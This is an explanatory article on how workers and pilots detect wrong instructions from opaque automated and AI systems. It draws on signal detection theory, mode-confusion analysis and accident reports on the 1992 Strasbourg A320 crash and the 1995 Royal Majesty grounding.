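# How workers detect errors in instructions from opaque AI systems

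## What it means to notice a wrong instruction

Many people now take instructions from software that gives them no reasons. A warehouse packer, for example, may have a screen that tells her which box to use for each order, which items to put in it and in what sequence. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes instructions of this kind at warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Suppose an order contains a kettle, two books and an umbrella, and they won't fit in the box shown on the screen. The packer can turn the kettle on its side and try again, fetch a larger box, split the order or call a supervisor, but she cannot find out why the software chose that box.

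Pilots, clinicians, drivers and shop staff face the same problem, usually with less obvious evidence than a lid that won't close. Lawmakers rely on them to solve it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and that many fields have come to regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Whether the safeguard works depends on what workers can perceive and what happens to them when they don't follow an instruction.

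### Opacity

A system is opaque to its user when she sees what to do but not why. The same system may be clear to someone else, such as the engineer who wrote the packing software. Opacity can have several causes, the simplest being that nobody put the reason for the instruction on the screen. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) lists three others, drawn from earlier work by Burrell: deliberate concealment, such as trade secrets; the user's lack of technical literacy; and the complexity and scale of the computation. The paper also describes opacity that comes from the organisation. Employers often get their software from an outside supplier, so a packer's manager may also be unable to explain why the software chose a particular box.

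These cases all look alike to the packer, but they need different fixes. If the software stores the umbrella's length but doesn't display it, a programmer can add a line to the screen. A prediction from a large neural network may have no reason short enough to fit there. A system can also be opaque without using AI, since even a three-line rule for choosing boxes is opaque if the packer never sees it. The OECD notes in a policy brief that software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers varies in sophistication and need not use AI.

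A system is more transparent the more it shows of its state, reasons, confidence or expected results. Workers can detect errors even when a system shows very little of these, because they can check an instruction against the world as well as against the reasoning behind it. To do this they need cues. A cue is anything a worker can perceive that is more likely when the instruction is wrong than when it is right. A lid that won't close is a good cue, but it doesn't prove the instruction is wrong, since lids also fail to close on badly stacked goods.

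### When advice becomes an instruction

An instruction is an output that tells a worker what to do and that her superiors expect her to follow. The OECD's list of instructing tools covers software that allocates schedules or activities, assigns clients to workers, or provides task instructions. The same wording can be advice or an instruction, depending on the workplace. "Recommended box: 4" is advice in a warehouse where packers choose as they like, but an instruction in one where a supervisor asks about every exception.

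*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management in the United States. It classes a system that makes recommendations as a manager when the institution expects staff to follow its output and they must justify any departure from it. The system is classed as an assistant if evaluating and overriding its output is a normal part of professional practice, as it was for the physicians interviewed.

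A worker's compliance is better evidence of what she believes when she is free to disregard the system. If a clinician follows a suggestion she could have ignored, her choice is some evidence of what she believed. A packer who must account for every exception may follow an instruction she knows is wrong because that is easier than explaining why she didn't.

### Four kinds of wrong instruction

An instruction can be wrong in several ways, and each leaves different cues behind.

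The system's data may be wrong. Suppose the catalogue still lists the measurements of last year's smaller kettle. The software then calculates correctly from the wrong measurements. The packer is holding the kettle, so she has better information than the software. If the screen displayed the stored measurements, she could find the error in seconds.

The rule or the prediction may be wrong. Suppose the measurements are right, but the rule only compares the items' total volume with the box's. A 90-centimetre umbrella passes because it has hardly any volume, but it cannot fit in a 40-centimetre cube at any angle. The packer discovers that fault at once. A faulty prediction is harder to catch. If software tells a bakery to make 60 loaves for Saturday and the bakery sells 35, the forecasting method may still be good, and the baker would need a run of bad Saturdays to conclude otherwise. Gaube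 and colleagues warn that some signals about an AI system appear only across many cases, so a person who handles one case at a time is unlikely to see them.

An instruction may be right for a goal that the worker does not share. Suppose software tells a packer to put a kettle in a box that fits so tightly that the order takes her three minutes instead of one, and her bonus depends on speed. The software has not malfunctioned. Algorithms have no purpose of their own, as Jarrahi and colleagues stress, so somebody has to define their objectives, and here somebody chose to save cardboard. Whether the instruction is wrong is open to dispute, and depends on whose goal sets the standard. If tight packing also breaks kettles, a packer who takes a larger box is serving the customer, and perhaps the company too. A researcher who scores her against the software's objective will still count the larger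 box as a mistake.

A worker may also misread a correct output because she is mistaken about the system's mode. A mode is a setting that determines what an input or display means or does. Suppose a packer's screen shows a "4", which means box size 4 in single-parcel mode and four separate boxes in split-order mode. A packer who mistakes one mode for the other is experiencing mode confusion. She may dismiss a sensible instruction as absurd, or carry out something that nobody intended. An automation surprise is the moment when a user finds the system doing something she did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998) apply the term to airline crews in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*.

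Whether transparency helps workers catch an error depends on the type of error. Showing stored measurements on the screen exposes a data error, and a clear mode label prevents a misreading. A statement of the objective would help the packer understand why her judgement about tight boxes differs from the software's output, but it would not help her detect a bad catalogue entry.

### From mismatch to departure

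Catching a wrong instruction and acting on it takes four steps, and the packer can fail at any of them. She has to notice a mismatch, such as goods that stand higher than the walls of the box. She has to attribute it to the system and not to herself. She has to decide to depart from the instruction, and she has to be able to do so, which requires larger boxes within reach and software that lets her scan one.

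Opacity probably does most of its harm when workers try to tell whether an error is theirs or the system's. If the goods don't fit the box, the packer may have stacked them badly, picked up an item from the next order or misread the box number. She can't tell where the fault lies because the software doesn't show its reasons, and since it has been right all morning, she might well reasonably doubt herself first.

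Gaube and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a person supervising an AI system monitors it, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. In their account, monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues are available and whether the person detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention depends on whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether any action is feasible given the time, effort and cost. This fits the packer's situation closely but imperfectly, because their definition of oversight requires explicit assignment and training, and nobody has appointed the packer to oversee anything. The framework does allow one person to be both user and overseer, with a radiologist as the example, but correcting a diagnostic tool is part of the job a radiologist trained for, while a packer has to interrupt her job to correct the packing software.

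A worker can easily be in a position to know that an instruction is wrong without having the power to change it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats an earlier argument that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This worker has the epistemic access but lacks the causal power. Lee and colleagues use the term "arbiter" for software that makes a consequential decision, such as refusing a loan, and leaves a bank employee to explain it to the customer. The employee may be quite sure that the refusal makes no sense but have little means of changing it.

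Researchers use different methods to study different steps, so two studies of "error detection" may not be measuring the same thing. Researchers who question a pilot during a simulated flight get evidence about noticing. Experiments that show volunteers advice and collect their final answers record the combined result of noticing, attributing and deciding, and the volunteers can usually depart from the advice without difficulty. A company's log of overrides omits workers who didn't complete every step, and it includes workers who departed for their own reasons, because an override is any departure from an instruction, whether or not the instruction was wrong. Sun and colleagues, for example, distinguish packers who had a better solution than the software from packers who were averse to the prescribed packing or unable to carry it out exactly.

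### Two follow rates

People depart from right instructions as well as wrong ones, so measuring how well they detect errors requires both the share of right instructions they follow and the share of wrong instructions they follow. Discrimination is the difference between the two shares.

discrimination = (rate of following right instructions) − (rate of following wrong instructions)

Compliance means following the system's instructions, whether they are right or wrong, so it rises when a worker follows more of either kind and the same share of the other. A packer who obeys every instruction follows 100% of the right ones and 100% of the wrong ones, and so has a discrimination of zero. Discrimination is also zero for a packer who never obeys (0% of each) and, on average, for one who decides by tossing a coin.

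The figures below are invented. They compare a display that shows only the instruction with one that shows more of the system's workings.

| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right instructions followed | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong instructions followed | 70% | 78% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 17 points |

People follow instructions more often when they see the fuller display, but they are slightly worse at telling right instructions from wrong ones. Measuring compliance alone would miss this decline.

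The fuller display can still lead to fewer mistakes, despite its lower discrimination. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 instructions are right, and that anyone who departs from a wrong one then does the right thing. With the plain display, people needlessly depart from 90 right instructions and follow 70 wrong ones, making 160 mistakes. With the fuller display, they depart from 45 right instructions and follow 78 wrong ones, making 123 mistakes. If only 500 of the 1,000 instructions are right, the plain display leads to fewer mistakes, 400 compared with 415. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the case with 900 right instructions, the fuller display prevents 45 needless departures but leads people to follow 8 more wrong instructions. It is therefore the worse choice wherever following a wrong instruction does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a needless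 departure. The ratio may well be lower than that for cardboard boxes, but it could be far higher on a hospital ward.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which instructions were wrong. An employer with a log of overrides often doesn't know this, unlike an experimenter who planted the errors.

The rates also don't show at which step people fail. People follow 70 of 100 wrong instructions on the plain display. Perhaps they don't notice the error in 30 of those, notice a mismatch in 15 but blame themselves, and know the other 25 are wrong but follow them because a supervisor is watching. Better cues might help with the first 30 but would not help with the last 25.

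### Automation bias, commission errors and omission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term a little more broadly to mean over-reliance on an automated system, including favouring its output despite contradictory information.

Two kinds of error can result. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, as when the packer forces the kettle into the small box and cracks it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, the screen normally flags parcels that contain batteries but fails to flag one, and the packer sends it off without the warning label. The rate of following wrong instructions is the rate of commission errors. Omission errors do not count toward either follow rate, because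 there is no instruction to follow or refuse, so a study must measure them separately.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, defines commission errors as following an automated directive either without checking it against other available information or despite contradicting indications from other sources. A packer who never looks at the kettle misses the cue that the instruction is wrong. If she sees that the kettle is too big and still follows the screen, she gives the cue too little weight, and a larger or brighter cue may not change her mind.

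Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace both commission and omission errors to automation bias when decision aids are imperfect. They link this bias to automation complacency, which occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, as they probably do for a packer with a queue of parcels.

Still, automation bias is only one possible explanation for an error. The packer who forces the kettle into the box while her supervisor watches has followed a wrong instruction, which is a commission error by the plain definition, but her search for information may have been faultless. Jarrahi and colleagues make a related point about cognitive complacency, the failure to inquire into what drives an algorithm's inferences. They think it may often be a form of helplessness that comes from an imbalance of power. If so, training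 workers to be more vigilant would address the wrong problem.

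## Theory: what a worker needs in order to detect an error

Even a packer who doesn't fear her supervisor or trust a screen over her own eyes will follow some wrong instructions, because her evidence is uncertain and refusing every doubtful instruction would waste too much time. Signal detection theory gives a way to work out how well she could possibly do. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, partly for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. A packer deciding whether the box number on her screen is wrong has much the same problem.

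### Evidence, sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose the packer glances at the goods and the box before she starts and gets an impression of how badly they fit. Call the strength of that impression x. Goods that fit sometimes look too big, and goods that don't fit sometimes look fine, so x varies from order to order whether the instruction is right or wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centres on 0 when the instruction is right and on a higher number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), when it is wrong.

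That number, d′, is her sensitivity. If d′ is 0, her impression doesn't help her tell right instructions from wrong ones. If d′ is 1 and she sees one right and one wrong instruction side by side, she will pick out the wrong one about 76% of the time. Clearer cues raise d′, and so does practice, because an experienced packer gets more information from the same glance.

She also needs a criterion, the value of x above which she challenges the instruction, meaning that she stops and questions it instead of following it. We assume for now that challenging a wrong instruction always puts it right. A challenge to a wrong instruction is a hit, and a challenge to a right one is a false alarm. With d′ fixed, she can get more hits only by lowering her criterion, which also produces more false alarms.

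A worker's hit rate is the percentage of wrong instructions she doesn't follow, and her false-alarm rate is the percentage of right instructions she doesn't follow. Her discrimination is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

### The best rule for challenging

The likelihood ratio of an impression is how many times as probable the impression is when the instruction is wrong as when it is right. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio equals exp(d′x − d′²/2). With d′ = 1, an impression of 0.5 has a ratio of 1, so it is equally probable in both cases, while an impression of 2 is about 4.5 times as probable if the instruction is wrong.

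Let e be the share of instructions that are wrong. Before the packer looks, the odds that an instruction is wrong are e to (1 − e), and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of what she sees. She does best to challenge whenever the loss she should expect from following is larger than the cost she should expect from challenging. Rearranging gives the rule:

challenge when likelihood ratio > ((1 − e) / e) × (cost of a needless challenge / cost of following a wrong instruction)

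Suppose a worker with a d′ of 1 receives 1,000 instructions, 5% of them wrong, and following a wrong instruction does ten times as much harm as needlessly challenging a right one. Her threshold for challenging an instruction is then a likelihood ratio of 19 × 1/10 = 1.9, which her impression reaches at x = 1.14. About 44% of wrong instructions and 13% of right ones reach that threshold, so she catches about 22 of the 50 errors and wrongly challenges about 120 of the 950 right instructions.

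She could not do better with any other criterion, although her performance may look poor. If each needless challenge counts as 1 and each wrong instruction she follows counts as 10, her errors total about 400, compared with 500 if she obeyed every instruction and 950 if she challenged every one.

Suppose the company improves the software until only 1% of instructions are wrong, while her eyesight stays the same. The threshold rises to 99 × 1/10 = 9.9, and her impression has to reach 2.79 before a challenge is worthwhile. On average, she catches 0.4 of the 10 errors and challenges about 3 correct instructions. Her total cost is about 99, compared with 100 if she had never looked at the goods, so looking saves her almost nothing.

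A more reliable system therefore gets fewer challenges even from a perfectly rational worker. The improvement is still well worth making, since the number of uncaught errors falls from about 28 to just under 10. But the share of errors that the packer catches falls from 44% to 4%. A company that relies on its workers to catch errors while it improves the software will find that they catch a smaller share, even if they are as diligent as before.

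Punishing challenges has the same effect, because it raises the first cost in the rule, the cost of a needless challenge. If that cost doubles, the packer catches about 10 errors in 50 instead of 22. If it rises to a little over five times its original level, her threshold rises by as much as it did when the error rate fell from 5% to 1%. If a supervisor reprimands her for every challenge, even justified ones, her threshold rises further, because the reprimand also reduces what she gains from being right.

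| Share of instructions wrong | d′ | Cost ratio | Threshold | Errors caught | Right instructions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 to 10 | 1.9 | 22 of 50 | 120 of 950 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 to 10 | 9.9 | 0.4 of 10 | 3 of 990 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 to 10 | 3.8 | 10 of 50 | 32 of 950 |
| 5% | 2 | 1 to 10 | 1.9 | 38 of 50 | 89 of 950 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 to 10 | 9.9 | 4 of 10 | 16 of 990 |

A worker's threshold depends on the costs she bears herself. Suppose a broken kettle costs the company 10 but costs the packer only 2, because the customer and the returns department bear the rest. If 5% of instructions are wrong, her threshold is 9.5 and she catches about 2 errors in 50. The company would call this automation bias, even though she has weighed her evidence correctly.

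The last two rows of the table show the effect of better cues. At a 5% error rate, raising d′ from 1 to 2 produces both more hits and fewer false alarms, which changing the criterion alone cannot do. At a 1% error rate, the same increase raises the number of errors caught from 0.4 to about 4.

The example also exposes a weakness in discrimination as a measure. The packer's discrimination is 32 points when 5% of instructions are wrong and 3 points when 1% are, yet she perceives the mismatch equally well in both cases. A researcher who finds low discrimination can't tell from that figure alone whether people failed to see the errors or wanted stronger evidence before acting. With both rates in hand she can work out d′. She converts each rate to its position on the bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

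d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

### The cost of checking

So far the packer's evidence has cost her nothing. Better evidence usually takes time, because she has to find a tape measure, open another screen or telephone someone. A check pays when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking

Suppose that measuring the goods takes 20 seconds and finds 80% of wrong boxes, and that each one found saves ten minutes of repacking and complaints. If 5% of instructions are wrong, measuring saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 seconds per order, which is more than the 20 seconds it takes, so she should measure every order. If 1% are wrong, it saves only about 5 seconds, so she shouldn't measure routinely.

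She can still measure when something looks odd, because the inequality uses her current estimate of the chance of error, and a bad first impression raises that estimate. Measuring breaks even when the estimate is about 4.2%. If it starts at 1%, she needs an impression with a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 to raise it that far. With a d′ of 1, she would then measure about 27 of the 1,000 orders and find a little over one of the 10 errors.

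Opacity can affect two of the terms, the effort a check takes and its chance of finding an error. Hiding the catalogue's measurements makes the packer's check take more effort, and hiding the reasons for an instruction may leave her with no check that would find the error. If the chance of finding an error is close to zero, as it may be for a baker who sees only the forecast, checking isn't worth the effort however much is at stake. By the same reasoning, workers will make little use of an explanation that takes longer to verify than the task takes to do. Researchers have tested this prediction with mazes.

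Pilots continuously make a similar trade-off. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), on an airliner crash near Strasbourg, describes confidence as what lets an operator assume that a system will behave as expected between checks. An operator with no confidence would have to check infinitely often. One with high confidence monitors very little and may miss what is really happening, while one with low confidence monitors so much that he may run out of mental capacity. The report adds that the compromise varies with the person and the circumstances, and that a pilot may have great confidence in one of an aircraft's systems and little in another.

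### What both models leave out

In both models, the worker decides about every instruction, but real workers don't attend to every instruction. Suppose the packer looks carefully at a random half of her orders and obeys the screen for the rest. At a 5% error rate, she will catch about 11 errors and make about 60 needless challenges. A researcher who calculated d′ from those totals would get 0.76 instead of 1, and might conclude that she needs clearer cues when she actually needs time to look at the orders.

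The models also leave out fatigue. They treat d′ and the effort of a check as fixed, but a tired packer probably sees less in the same glance, and walking to fetch the tape measure takes her more effort at the end of a shift than at the start.

The most awkward omission is the possibility that the worker is wrong about e. Suppose she believes that 1% of instructions are wrong when the true figure is 5%. She will apply the threshold of 9.9 and catch about 2 of the 50 errors in 1,000 instructions. This may reinforce her mistake, because noticing so few errors gives her good reason to think the software is excellent. The other 48 may become apparent only in customers' kitchens, and nobody may tell her.

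### Machine model, user model and display

Signal detection theory applies to a worker who knows what would count as an error but is unsure whether she is seeing one. In a mode confusion, she may see the display clearly but misunderstand what it means. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, describe a pilot as interpreting information through a mental model of how the automation works. They trace surprise to an error in either the model or the information that enters it, and they count misreading a display, or attending to the wrong one, as an error in the information.

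Trippe and Mauro examined 234 reports from 2012 in which airline crews described unexpected actions by the automation. They identified the trigger in 213 of these, and 66% of those cases involved human error in operating the automatic flight system. In about half of the error cases, the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. Because pilots chose what to report and the researchers had to infer some sequences of events from the pilots' narratives, these proportions don't measure how often each kind of surprise happens in flight.

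Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal way to look for such surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. The analyst first writes a machine model, which lists the states the system can be in and the events that move it between them. The analyst then writes a user model, which lists the states the user thinks are possible and how the user thinks events move the system between them. The display links the two models by determining which of the machine's changes the user can see.

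The analyst starts both models in matching states and applies every possible event to both, noting each pair of states that results. She repeats this from every new pair until no more appear. Any pair in which the user expects one behaviour and the machine will produce another is a possible mode confusion. A machine with 20 states and a user model with 5 can give at most 100 pairs, few enough to check by hand. Real autopilots have far more states. John Rushby, a computer scientist, proposed giving the search to a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and prints the sequence of events that led to any forbidden state it finds.

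*Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes an autopilot in which the pilot sets a target altitude and turns a wheel to choose how fast the aircraft climbs towards it. If he turns the wheel early in the climb, the aircraft climbs at the new rate and levels off at the target. If he turns it after the autopilot has begun to level off, the aircraft flies away from the target. Suppose the pilot's user model has only one rule, that the wheel changes the rate of climb. If he turns the wheel while the aircraft is levelling off, the search reaches a pair in which he expects the aircraft to level off at the target and it will not. The mode label doesn't help him, because it is the same whether the aircraft is going to level off at the target or fly away from it.

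A pilot could avoid this problem by learning the rule and watching the altitude, and Sherry and colleagues built a training program to teach such rules, derived from a model of the actual autopilot software. Training helps much less when the user has no way to tell two machine states apart. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes such a case in the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. Several automatic systems could move the tailplane and push the nose down. When the autopilot did this, pulling back on the control column tripped a switch that stopped the tailplane motor. When a system called MCAS did it, that switch was disabled and the motor kept running. A pilot who didn't know which system was responsible couldn't predict whether pulling back would work. Barshi and colleagues call the behaviour apparently non-deterministic,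 because it seemed unpredictable to the pilot although the designer could predict it perfectly. They suggest a conspicuous mode label, an alert or better education as possible remedies.

Formal searches can also find problems that nobody has yet met in flight. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reports that a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used model checking and theorem proving to analyze a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. In theorem proving, software helps to prove that a property holds in every case. The analysis was only partial, but it found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

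A search of this kind shows that a confusion can happen, but not how often it will. Its results also depend on the user model the analyst chose. Barshi and colleagues point out that a real user's model decays without recent experience and degrades under fatigue and stress, so a design that passes when the pilot is assumed to be well rested and well trained may still confuse a real pilot.

### The Strasbourg crash

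On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts established by the investigation* (1993) gives the aircraft's rate of descent as 3,300 feet per minute, compared with about 800 for the published approach.

An A320 pilot could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees, in flight-path-angle mode, or as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical-speed mode. A button switched between the modes, but both used the same knob and display window. *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator (the FAA), reports that an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". During the approach briefing, the captain had correctly worked out that he needed an angle of 3.3 degrees.

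Unlike the packer, who takes instructions from a machine, the pilot in this case was instructing one. The pilot still had to judge from cues whether the system was doing what he thought it was doing, and the formal account applies directly to him.

The Commission of Investigation found that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode, but could not establish with certainty how the descent came about. It considered three explanations possible, the last in two versions.

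| Explanation | Mode the pilot had in mind | Actual mode | Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| He forgot to change mode, or pressed the wrong button, and set 3.3 degrees | Angle | Vertical speed | Quite probable |
| He meant to use vertical speed but dialled the number from the briefing mechanically | Vertical speed | Vertical speed | Quite probable |
| He pressed the right button and it failed | Angle | Vertical speed | Not very probable |
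| He set a correct rate and a fault corrupted it on its way to the autopilot | Vertical speed | Vertical speed | Not very probable |

Later accounts tend to tell only the first story, and according to the FAA summary, the investigators thought it "highly probable". But the official report describes both stories as "quite probable".

Under the first explanation, the two models stopped matching at a single step. The autopilot had been in vertical-speed mode while the controller guided the aircraft through its turns. The captain then had to press the mode button before setting the angle. If he forgot, or pressed an identical button, beside the knob, that changed the units of altitude, his user model switched to angle mode while the autopilot stayed in vertical-speed mode. According to the commission, trainees made such errors fairly often and crews usually caught them quickly. It estimated from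 reported incidents that such an error went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours.

The displays did distinguish the two modes, so an analyst who assumed that pilots read everything in front of them would have passed this design. The window showed a decimal point in one mode but not the other, along with the mode's initials in letters about a third of the height of the numerals. The primary flight display, the main screen in front of each pilot, named the current mode and drew a box around it for ten seconds after a change. To find the confusion, the analyst has to use a user model that includes only the two digits. That assumption is reasonable, since Rosenkrans cites Boeing research in which 30–40% of mode changes on a similar display went undetected. The commission thought that a pilot who had once confused 33 with 3.3 could hardly discover the mistake by looking at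 the number again.

If the second explanation is true, the captain knew which mode he was in but entered a number that belonged to the other. Strictly speaking, this isn't mode confusion, and a search for mismatched modes would have found nothing. An analyst would catch the error only if her models included what the pilot meant by the number as well as which mode he had in mind.

The crew had just under a minute to notice. The vertical speed indicator passed 1,000 feet per minute about 44 seconds before impact, and a few seconds later it should have turned amber and stayed amber. The nose was also unusually low. About 28 seconds before impact, the captain saw that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he didn't ask why the speed was rising. Of the four steps from noticing to departure, he noticed something but did not attribute it to the autopilot. The commission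 thought he might have been mentally overloaded, but considered it much more probable that he was almost totally confident the autopilot would do what he had asked, or thought he had asked. He seems to have been generally wary of the A320, which fits the commission's point that a pilot may distrust an aircraft and still trust one of its functions completely.

Both pilots were also busy. They had turned too tightly towards the approach path, and their recorded conversation is nearly all about getting back to it and about the flaps and landing gear. In signal detection theory, a descent at four times the proper rate is very strong evidence of an error, but the pilots had to look at the indicator to use that evidence. They also had little experience on the A320, 162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot. The commission attributed their failure to react to the indicator more to its novelty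 for them than to its design. They had probably not flown the aircraft long enough to recognise an abnormal reading at a glance.

The commission concluded that the design of the vertical-mode controls could have contributed to the accident (reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*), but it could not show that the layout of the controls caused it. The Commission of Investigation (1993) recommended that the panel show both targets unambiguously in their current units, and that the primary flight display start showing the selected target. Airbus's later display shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", according to the FAA.

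A four-digit display would help a pilot who had forgotten the mode or had dialled the briefed number out of habit. It would not help a pilot whose correct setting was corrupted on its way to the autopilot, because the window would still show the number he chose. To detect that error, he would need to see the value the autopilot had actually received.

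## Accident reports: which warning signs were present and missed

Accident investigators can often use flight recorders, wreckage and sworn testimony to establish to the second what a display showed. They are usually much less certain how people interpreted it. Their reports are therefore good evidence of which cues were available, but weaker evidence of why people missed them.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

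On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were in the shipping lane, about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the navigation error to a loose cable.

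The cable connecting the GPS receiver to its antenna came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without satellite signals, the receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, repeatedly adding the distance and direction from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass to the last known position. This method does not correct for wind or current, so the calculated position stayed on the planned route while an east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off course.

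The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, about as loud as a wristwatch's. From then on it displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for the missing satellite solution, in characters much smaller than the position. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had not connected its switch for an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot never checked for the mark. The autopilot's manufacturer had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blanks or stop updating its position, while the receiver's manufacturer had assumed that any device using the data would check for the mark. As a result, the map on the console continued to show the ship on its intended track.

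To detect bad GPS data, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both devices calculated position from the same speed and heading, so their results matched and the alarm did not sound.

The captain also required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the position from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the map. Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, call the ship's redundancy little more than "skin deep", because the ship had several sources of position but the crew used only one for all their checks.

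The ship had an independent source of position, a receiver for the Loran-C system of land-based radio stations. After the grounding, it showed the ship's true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted steadily, the GPS position would have been about 14 miles off by 17:00. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C fault and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer said he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS.

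Two more instruments could have exposed the error. A logging machine at the back of the bridge printed the GPS course and speed. For almost the whole voyage, the printed course alternated between 197° and 000° and the speed was 12.7 knots, while the ship was steering about 336°, mostly at about 19 knots. Anyone who read the printout would have seen that something was wrong, but the NTSB mentions no officer who did. The depth sounder had an alarm that the officers normally set to 3 metres of water under the keel. That night the alarm was still set to 0, the setting for harbours. At 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

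In the last few hours, the crew also had cues from outside the ship.

| Time | Cue | Who perceived it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target where the BA buoy, at the entrance to the Boston lanes, should have been | Chief officer | Took it for the BA buoy and told the master that the ship had passed it |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light to port | Port lookout | Told the second officer, who acknowledged the report and did nothing |
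| Shortly afterwards | Several high red lights to port | Both lookouts | The same |
| 20:42–20:46 | Radio calls from two fishing boats to a "cruise boat" far west of the lanes | Possibly the second officer | No reply |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the next buoy, BB | Second officer | Told the master that he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | Port lookout | Told the second officer, who acknowledged the report and did nothing |
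| About 22:20 | The ship swerved | Second officer and master | The second officer took manual control, and the master ran to the bridge |
| 22:25 | The ship grounded | | |

The chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the BA buoy, but it was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. He had checked the GPS position against radar, and by coincidence the check seemed to confirm a false position. He didn't tell the master that he had only seen the buoy on radar, and the master didn't ask.

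The second officer, by contrast, knew he hadn't seen the BB buoy. He testified that he told the master he had seen it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and because the radar might not have reflected the buoy. The standing orders required him to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time.

Explaining away each cue separately is dangerous because several weak cues can add up to a strong warning. Suppose an officer initially puts the chance that the GPS is badly wrong at 1 in 10,000, then notices four oddities, each five times as likely if the GPS is badly wrong as if it is not. One oddity raises the chance to about 1 in 2,000, which he may reasonably ignore. All four together, if they are independent, raise it to about 6%. That is clearly enough to justify changing the radar's range from 6 miles to 12, which takes a moment and, according to the NTSB, would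 have revealed Nantucket. An officer who finds a separate excuse for each oddity and then forgets it never puts the chance above about 1 in 2,000.

All the watch officers said that they knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant and had seen them many times before, but had not noticed them on this voyage. The GPS signal sometimes failed for a few minutes, which the officers called "chopping". When it did, the map jumped about and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The NTSB suggested that the officers had come to rely on the alarm and paid little attention to the letters. It called this "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's term for treating a backup warning as the main source of information. On this voyage the map didn't jump and the alarm didn't sound, so the officers probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS. The GPS had also been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought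 the officers may have concluded that they didn't need a second source.

Johnson and colleagues describe a similar case on a much smaller vessel, the Sanga Na Langa, which struck a rock off New Zealand in 2006. The skipper knew the rocks were there, and his display showed them some distance to starboard. As far as he knew, the GPS had always been accurate. A lookout saw broken water about ten seconds before the impact. The next day, the skipper noticed that the GPS placed his vessel on top of a small island.

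### Air France 447, 2009

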